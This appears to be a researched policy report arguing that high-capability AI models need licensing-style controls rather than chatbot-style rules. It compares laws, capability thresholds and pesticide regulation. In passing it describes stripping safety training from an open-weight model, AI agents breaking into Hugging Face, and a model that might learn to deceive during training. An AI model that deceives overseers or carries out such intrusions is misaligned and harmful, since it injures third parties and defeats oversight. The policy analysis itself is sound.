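# Governing high-capability AI models as production tools rather than consumer chatbots

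## How chatbots are governed, and what a high-capability model is

A high-capability AI model is a general AI model that has advanced abilities in cybersecurity or biology, or can work on its own for long stretches. These abilities are dual-use. Security engineers and drug researchers want them for their daily work, but an intruder or a maker of biological weapons could want them too, and would often make much the same request. Governing such a model as a production tool means treating it as equipment for consequential work, under rules that depend on what it can do and who operates it. Most people know AI through consumer chatbots, services in which members of the public converse with a model, mostly one reply at a time. Lawmakers in Europe, California and China have already written rules for these services.

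### Models, products and agents

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The product that customers use adds other parts to the model, including the chat window, the accounts, the company's standing instructions to the model and the filters. One model can power a bank's help desk, a homework app and a flirtatious companion character at the same time.

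An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent with access to an airline account can cancel a flight, rather than just explain how to cancel it as a chatbot would.

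Developers supply models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that after release, a host can monitor use, limit its rate, cut off a customer, update the protections or withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain argue for restricting access to the most capable systems, but they grant that open weights allow private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies.

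What a model can do also differs from what a given user can get out of it, because developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use. They train models to refuse some requests, check accounts, and run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and replies and flag or block those in a forbidden category. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. On a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

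Safeguards can also be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. A model's refusal to do a task is therefore weak evidence that it can't do it.

### Three laws and where they stand

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out its four duties. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use a system in a professional capacity, must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation,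 and must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

The marking duty is not yet fully in operation, because systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also make clear that Article 50 covers AI systems, including chatbots, but does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models they are built on. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can therefore owe these duties itself, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

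California's law covers a narrower subject but has more substantial requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. The word "only" matters because people use general assistants for both office work and company. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) more cautiously warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear.

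On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), which replaces SB 243's duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors with a much longer children's code. SB 243's duties towards users in general remain. Lawmakers named the new law Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT; his parents allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the chatbot gave him information about methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start only on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

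China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them jointly. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), says they cover services to the Chinese public that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are not covered unless they involve such interaction. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes this as a boundary between tools and relationships, and reports that the country's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised persona services on the day the rules took effect.

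### The usual instruments, and when they act

**Telling users that they are talking to a machine** protects them from misplaced trust at the start of a conversation. Article 50 requires the notice no later than the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. By contrast, SB 243 requires the general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The Chinese measures require providers to inform users in any case, and to add reminders for every two hours of continuous use when a user shows signs of dependence.

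The European Commission also applies the European disclosure duty to AI agents. An agent that books, negotiates or writes letters for somebody should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for, wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The disclosure protects people who never chose to use AI, such as a hotel clerk. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines that produce no output meant for a person.

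**Age checks** protect children and take place before a conversation or at its start. Adam's Law will require operators either to establish each user's age by specified methods or to treat every user as a child. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, has an app request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the app is downloaded and launched. By default, children in California will be limited to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. They will get no push notifications, and the chatbot will keep no lasting memory of earlier chats, though the memory rule loosens somewhat from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. In China, the check puts minors into a restricted mode. Providers there may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to any minor, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children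 under 14.

**Self-harm protocols** apply during a conversation, when a user shows signs of danger. SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains such a protocol, which must include referral to a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. The Chinese rules require a provider that detects a threat to life to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Adam's Law goes less far, but provides for notice to parents in certain cases.

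**Content moderation** happens as the system produces a reply, usually before the user reads it. The operator checks requests and replies against a list of forbidden categories and blocks or changes what matches. Some moderation happens earlier, when the developer cleans the training data. The forbidden categories depend on whom the legislature wants to protect. California's list is mainly meant to protect children who use chatbots. It bans simulated romance, claims to be conscious and excessive flattery, though it also covers encouragement to hurt other people. China's list bans emotional manipulation of the user, but also content that endangers national security, spreads rumours or defames somebody, so it also protects the state and third parties.

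**Labels on generated media** protect people who encounter an output outside the conversation and may never have used the product themselves. In one example from the guidelines, someone makes a deepfake for a private Christmas card. The company that provides the software must still embed a machine-readable mark in the picture, but the sender doesn't have to add a visible label because the use is purely personal.

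**Consumer-protection enforcement** mostly comes after harm or a breach. The US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has investigated companies' chatbot policies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations. Companies that breach the European marking duty can be fined €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines specific to the Chinese measures are capped at about $30,000, which is trivial for a large platform, but the authorities can also order a service to close.

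Some duties apply before a chatbot launches. Chinese providers must assess a human-like service and file a report with the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. According to Latham & Watkins, the assessment includes training data, the handling of users in crisis, hours of use, and protections for minors and the elderly. Adam's Law will require a documented assessment of risks to children before a new or substantially modified companion chatbot is made available to Californians. It will also require independent audits later, with the earliest due by January 2029.

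### Three kinds of ability

*Cyber ability* is skill at finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them to break in. For example, someone might give a model the source code of a web server and ask it to find a mistake that would let an outsider take control. The server's maintainer could use the answer to fix the mistake, but a thief who got it first could use it to break in. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. Opus 5.5, another of its models, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. These are Anthropic's own figures, and finding known flaws does not establish how often a model would find new ones.

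*Biological ability* covers knowledge and design work in the life sciences. One task is to design a "binder", a protein that attaches firmly to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a virus's surface. Drug developers look for binders because they can block what they attach to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing them from scratch. The test measures useful laboratory design, not weapon-making, and a person still has to produce the protein and see whether it works. Anthropic nonetheless judges that its most capable models' knowledge of biology is advanced enough for someone to misuse it to create dangerous weapons.

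*Long-running autonomy* is an agent's ability to complete long-horizon tasks, which would take a skilled person hours or days, with little supervision. For example, a firm might ask an agent in the evening to move its customer records to a new database. Overnight, the agent reads the old code, writes and runs new code, and corrects the errors. It could delete the wrong table by mistake, and the damage would be done before anyone checked.

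Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming, and at level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for extended periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world, which is roughly where the overnight database job belongs. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. The scale comes with no test for placing a particular product on it, but it separates autonomy from knowledge. Two equally skilled systems can pose very different risks, because a mistake or misuse has wider effects when no person has to approve the next step.

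## Why chatbot rules miss the main risks of these models

The European, Californian and Chinese rules mostly govern conversations with chatbots. The argument that they miss the main risks of high-capability models has five steps, some better supported than others.

### 1. The person harmed is usually a third party

When an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the attack harms patients who have never used the model. Telling the intruder that he is talking to a machine, checking his age or limiting his daily use does not protect them.

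In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Duties owed to users would not have protected Hugging Face, because it wasn't a user of these agents.

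The claim that chatbot rules protect users while the main risks fall on outsiders fits cyber and biological misuse better than accidents. With long-running agents, the operator is often the first to suffer, as when a firm's own agent deletes its customer records. Some chatbot rules also protect outsiders, such as the European duties on AI agents and deepfakes.

### 2. The harm lies in a sequence of actions

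Content moderation typically judges one request or one reply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing to explain why this is a problem. In phishing, an attacker tricks people into giving up their passwords. The attacker scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a persuasive message, and then uses the passwords that come back. A model that gets only the request for a persuasive email cannot distinguish phishing from marketing, because the plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's own software.

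The Hugging Face intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company needed its own AI agents to work out what had happened and to separate real damage from decoys.

A filter on replies can catch those that are dangerous by themselves, such as working code for an attack. A developer that hosts its model can also review a whole session or an account's history, although an attacker can split the work between accounts or models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls on the model will either block too much or fail against determined attackers. Their example more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that whoever does the checking has to look at more than one reply at a time.

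### 3. A defender and an attacker can send the same request

OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards to ordinary users, and with looser ones to security workers it has vetted through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, compares how the versions answer the same two requests.

In the first request, a user asks for a documented, working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known software flaw. Defenders use such demonstrations to check that a fix works. For an ordinary user, either the system flags the chat and points to the vetting programme, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the vulnerable version. For a vetted user, the model writes the demonstration and documents how to protect against the attack.

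The second request is to try the attack on a named live system. This time GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted user, and instead offers a plan limited to systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant available to a smaller group of users under stronger checks, builds tools for the attack and successfully tests them on a test service.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The answers differ because of who is asking. Nothing in the second request, as published, shows that the user has permission to attack the named system. Someone has to establish that permission outside the conversation, and a list of forbidden topics provides no way to do so.

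The company chose these two examples, and they don't measure how often each version gets the decision right. But Hugging Face ran into the same problem during a real attack investigation. Its staff first tried to analyse the July attack with hosted models, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration over this episode led to an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations, which Nvidia launched to develop open security tools.

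Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That experience does show that refusing requests by topic can hinder defenders. Vetting users has a weakness too, because a person's identity doesn't show what they intend to do. Someone who steals a vetted account also gets the answers available to a vetted user, which is presumably why OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins.

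### 4. Rare events dominate the expected damage

Expected damage is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that one chatbot conversation in 1,000 does $100 of harm, while one task in 10 million given to a high-capability model does $10 billion of harm. The expected damage is 10 cents per conversation and $1,000 per task. Yet an evaluator who ran 10,000 sample tasks would have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing the disaster, so the model's average behaviour would look excellent.

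*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, reports that some AI systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded. This is evidence that safeguards can be fairly robust, as the paper argues, but an attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it until the developer closes the gap.

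This step has the weakest evidence of the five, because it depends entirely on probabilities that nobody has measured. If the disaster in the example happened once in 10 trillion tasks, the expected damage per task would fall to a tenth of a cent, well below the chatbot's. Chatbots also cause rare and terrible harm, including suicides, that an average would hide. But one conversation seldom injures more than a few people, while a pathogen or a flaw in widely used software can affect millions.

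### 5. Harm can occur before any public release

Fortune reports that OpenAI has said its own models, including one it had not yet released, drove the break-in at Hugging Face. Chatbot laws do little to address this risk, because the pre-launch assessments that California and China require don't cover what a model might do to third parties while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI responded by putting stricter controls on its research infrastructure, accepting that this would slow its research. The usual chatbot rules don't require developers to do anything comparable.

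Some models may never reach the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. Such a model has no consumer users for a consumer protection law to protect.

One incident is enough to prove that harm can occur before a model is released, so oversight that begins at launch can come too late. It doesn't prove that such harm is common.

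### What treating a model as a production tool means

Several writers have looked for a better comparison than the chatbot. *Anthropic's Mythos moment*, by Barbeschi and Fayad, recommends treating such models "less as consumer products and more as strategic assets". Crespo's *Claude Mythos* compares them with aviation and nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate safety before they use a system at scale. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. Comparisons with weapons and reactors suit the worst cases but are a poor guide to everyday work, such as an engineer asking a model to check some code. Dangerous equipment in ordinary commercial use is a closer comparison for that work.

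Rules for such equipment usually start by requiring a qualified operator. For a model, this means checking a person's identity, skill and reasons for wanting access. The rules also limit what the operator may do with the equipment. For example, a security firm might be allowed to attack its clients' systems during an agreed test, but nobody else's.

The machine has guards that stay on even when a qualified person is using it. In OpenAI's programme, GPT-5.5 refuses vetted users less often, but the safeguards still block requests to steal credentials, spread malware or attack other people's systems. An inspector can examine how the operator has used the equipment, which for a model requires records of whole tasks. Somebody can also take the equipment away. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this for individual users of AI. A virologist, for example, could get fuller access after verification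 but would lose it for trying to defeat the safeguards.

### A worked comparison: restricted-use pesticides

US pesticide law contains all of these elements. Pesticides are also products that professionals need and that can injure people who never bought them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers each pesticide and classifies it for general use, restricted use or both. The EPA must restrict any use that may generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", including injury to the applicator, even when people follow the directions or common practice. If the danger is acute poisoning of the applicator or others through the skin or by inhalation, only a certified applicator or someone under their direct supervision may apply the pesticide.

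Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), EPA must find that a product is hazardous enough to restrict, that a label would not deal with the hazard, that restriction would reduce the risk, and that this reduction would outweigh the lost benefits. As part of the hazard test, EPA considers restricting a product for homes and institutions if, as diluted for use, a swallowed dose of 1.5 grams or less per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals. For most other uses, the threshold is 50 milligrams per kilogram, measured on the product as sold. The regulation also restricts aldicarb on ornamental plants because of its accident history.

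A label is enough only if the user needs no special training and minor departures from the instructions cause few or no significant adverse effects. This is a practical way to handle rare events, because the law doesn't rely on instructions to the general public when a small mistake can do great harm.

The remaining elements apply after the classification:

- **Operators.** EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) raised the standard of competence for certified applicators and strengthened safety training for the people who work under them.
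- **Uses.** A product registered for apples may not legally go on grapes, and an insecticide for outdoor use may not be used in a building, as EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report* explains.
- **Inspection.** Commercial applicators must keep records when they apply restricted-use products, and EPA can inspect and copy them, according to Pesticide Environmental Stewardship's *Requirements for Non-Private Applicators*.

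Dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift onto neighbouring farms, is an example of how this system works. In February 2026, EPA approved spraying it over growing cotton and soybeans that tolerate it (EPA, 2026). Only certified applicators may spray it, and they must take training every year and record every application. They may spray only in winds of 3 to 10 miles per hour, never from the air, and normally with a 240-foot downwind buffer. Violations can lead to fines, or to prosecution if deliberate. The approval lasts for two growing seasons, but EPA says it may revoke it sooner.

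Licensing this kind of spraying didn't settle whether it was safe, and withdrawing it was slow once growers depended on it. EPA first allowed it in 2016, then changed the terms in 2017 and 2018 after growers reported damaged crops (EPA, 2024). A federal appeals court struck down the approvals in 2020 because the agency had "substantially understated risks". EPA issued new ones, and another court struck those down in February 2024. EPA still let farmers use existing stocks for the 2024 season because millions of gallons were already in the supply chain and most growers had ordered seed for crops that tolerate the chemical.

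### Where the comparison breaks down

**A model is general-purpose.** The EPA can list the crops on which a farmer may use a weedkiller, but no regulator could list the permitted uses of a model that drafts contracts, tests networks and designs proteins. It is also unclear what a general operator's certificate would certify, since an expert in network security may know nothing about biological viruses. Regulators would have to grant permission for particular model abilities, and they have no measure of those abilities equivalent to the lethal dose used for toxicity.

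Downloaded model weights can be copied and used indefinitely, whereas existing stocks of the herbicide dicamba run out as people spray them. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than dicamba, because customers have no stock left to use once the developer cuts them off.

**Models change quickly.** OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after GPT-5.5. Changing a model's weights, filters or connected tools can make an earlier assessment out of date. EPA normally reviews a classification at set points, such as when a company seeks to register a new active ingredient. Regulators who took years to revise the conditions on a model would always be assessing an old version.

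**Developers also sell the model to the public.** Pesticide law has a partial answer, since the EPA can classify one product for both general and restricted use and require separate directions for each. The 2016 regulations restrict all chloropicrin formulations stronger than 2% but leave weaker ones unclassified for most outdoor uses. The weaker formulations contain less of the poison, whereas anyone who defeats a public model's safeguards may get its full capabilities.

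Pesticide certification mainly tests whether an applicator is competent enough to avoid accidents, but vetting a model's users must also deal with people who intend harm. An AI agent can also take steps that no operator asked for, which a pesticide cannot do. The comparison with pesticides is more useful for showing which powers a regulatory regime needs than for deciding how to classify a model.

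### Objections

The simplest objection is that existing law is enough. Breaking into a computer and making a biological weapon are crimes whatever tools are used, so the law could punish the people who do these things and leave toolmakers and honest users alone. Kapoor and Narayanan offer historical support in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software, which the government argued would help criminals. Those restrictions were later lifted, and encryption now protects online banking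 and shopping.

This is a good argument against banning a technology for everyone, but a weaker one against checking who uses its most dangerous functions. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught, and when Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, it could not say which model the attacker had used. Punishment also cannot undo an epidemic. Society has laws against poisoning people but also restricts who may buy certain poisons.

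Narayanan and Kapoor propose a more ambitious alternative, which is to build defences downstream, where attacks do their damage. Against phishing, they would rely on email scanning, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would control the purchase of materials and screen orders. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on a model inferring its user's intent. Restricting models can even weaken the defence. Google, for instance, has added language models to its automated tools for finding flaws in open-source software. A model trained to refuse such work would be useless for this, while determined attackers would train their own.

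Their later essay adds that restriction can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that relies on a single chokepoint fails everywhere at once when somebody gets past it. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive, with licences for each release and limits on open weights. On this view, governments should focus on schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that can't yet defend themselves.

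In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's wider theory, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. But Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. They say it doesn't depend on slow adoption, since an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to change how it works.

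The two approaches are closer than their advocates sometimes suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and concede that governments have done little to build the defences they recommend. A few months' delay is worth little unless defenders use it to repair systems. Vetting users also partly answers the complaint that a model lacks context, because the check happens outside the model. The rest of the objection is still serious, because controlling access to hosted models can't be the main long-term protection if comparable open-weight models keep arriving within months.

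A last objection is that calling these models production tools could draw attention away from the lonely teenagers who still talk to them. The label could also help a company claim the exemption for business tools in California's companion-chatbot law. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes. The five steps don't affect those laws either. A company that offers one model to both the public and vetted professionals needs crisis protocols and age checks for the public, and operator checks, limits on use and monitoring for the professionals.

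## Deciding which models need tighter control

AI models have no measure of danger equivalent to a pesticide's lethal dose, so governments and developers use substitutes. The main ones are the computing power used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, the use it is offered for, and the size of the company that built it.

### Compute, capability and declared use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Toh and Jain note that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model would be just below that threshold.

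A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test, but this figure doesn't show what the finished model can do. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests using compute as a first signal, then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

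Capability thresholds describe the danger more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development, even without a planned release. The framework aims to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

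Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The notes *CB Threat Models* define CB-1. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, describes the current version of CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
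| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal |
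| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, shown for example by sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
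| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish |

Developers agree more on which cyber threats to guard against than on where to set thresholds for them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most cyber thresholds concern either novices who could carry out sophisticated attacks with a model's help or AI systems that attack without any human help. But Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled" attacker, while one of Meta's depends on whether a system can automatically break into a well-protected corporate network. Because thresholds use words such as "significant," each developer must decide how much help is too much. The thresholds also barely address expert, well-funded attackers, who could do the greatest harm.

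A law might instead base its rules on declared use, with stricter rules for a model when it screens loan applications than when it suggests recipes. This targets the uses with serious consequences and leaves developers free to experiment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, shows how far such rules can reach. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs and services. An employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

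Rules about how a model is used also come too late if the model learns to deceive people during training, because users can seldom detect the deception. Attackers will not say that they plan to use a model for an attack. The declared use can therefore justify adding controls, but it is a poor reason to remove them.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on the size of the developer. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this figure only as an illustration.

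One argument against rules that check models one by one is that they would miss many dangers that come from how a company works. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It could also combine a skilled agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that does.

A law about models must define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law about companies could instead require regular reports on any dangerous abilities a company has found, and an extra report when it makes a major decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with US banking law. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.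 Covering only companies that spend above a high threshold would also spare start-ups, and the threshold wouldn't need updating as often as a technical one.

They also warn against making dangerous abilities the legal trigger, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept rules for companies as a foundation but doubt these are enough. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would presumably cover. They say the rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development scattered across many organisations. Licences could protect established companies from competitors, and compliance could become box-ticking.

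Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate part of this reply. They argue that if a company split itself up to stay below the spending threshold, courts could use existing legal doctrines to treat the related firms as one. But they concede that company rules may not be adequate once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the best ones, and that they have no very good answer for those models. A laboratory that spent $5 million adapting a downloaded model to design viruses would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, so the rule would not cover it.

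Company size also can't determine which of a company's models need tighter control, since one developer may offer both a homework helper and a tool for breaking into servers. Size is better suited to deciding which developers must examine their models and report what they find. A capability threshold can then determine which models to restrict. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which the law would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and regulate all of that developer's risky activities.

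### "Cannot rule out": the thresholds in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI started from past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid detection. It linked a test to each skill and set a pass mark. Since a High model should pass all three tests, failing one was a reason to place a model below High.

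Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and OpenAI later explained that the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. This did not prove it was High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated company network, for example, has no defenders who might notice an intruder. But OpenAI no longer had evidence that the model was below High, so it applied the stricter rules.

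Restricting a model that may be dangerous is sensible if missing a dangerous model does much more harm than restricting a harmless one. If missing one is 100 times as harmful, restriction is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. The drawback is that outsiders can then infer less from the label "High" about what a model can do. Small differences can also change a model's classification. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on one of the three tests, and on the test of consistency it scored 90%, up from 87%.

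OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI immediately began to tighten security around the model and monitor its agents for risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

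By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached the level, which it had earlier been unable to rule out. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

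This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, but the classification still required judgement because the definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the detailed examples concern browsers and one operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the company's first at the Critical level.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, it paused some work in August and continued other work under stricter controls. The strictness of a capability level therefore depends on the measures a developer attaches to it.

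Anthropic also applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold for them, according to gentic.news, an AI news site. The site also reports that Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generation to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, yet introduced protective measures for both. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says it applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas.

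### Classifying three systems on four axes

Toh and Jain's *Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* combines several triggers. It has three tiers of access:

- **Tier 1** is for learning. Anyone may use these systems anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
- **Tier 2** is for research and development. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.
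- **Tier 3** is for the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations get access, and the host records their use and can cut them off.

A system receives a rating from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety. Its tier is the highest of these ratings, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). Purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so calling a powerful model educational does not put it in Tier 1.

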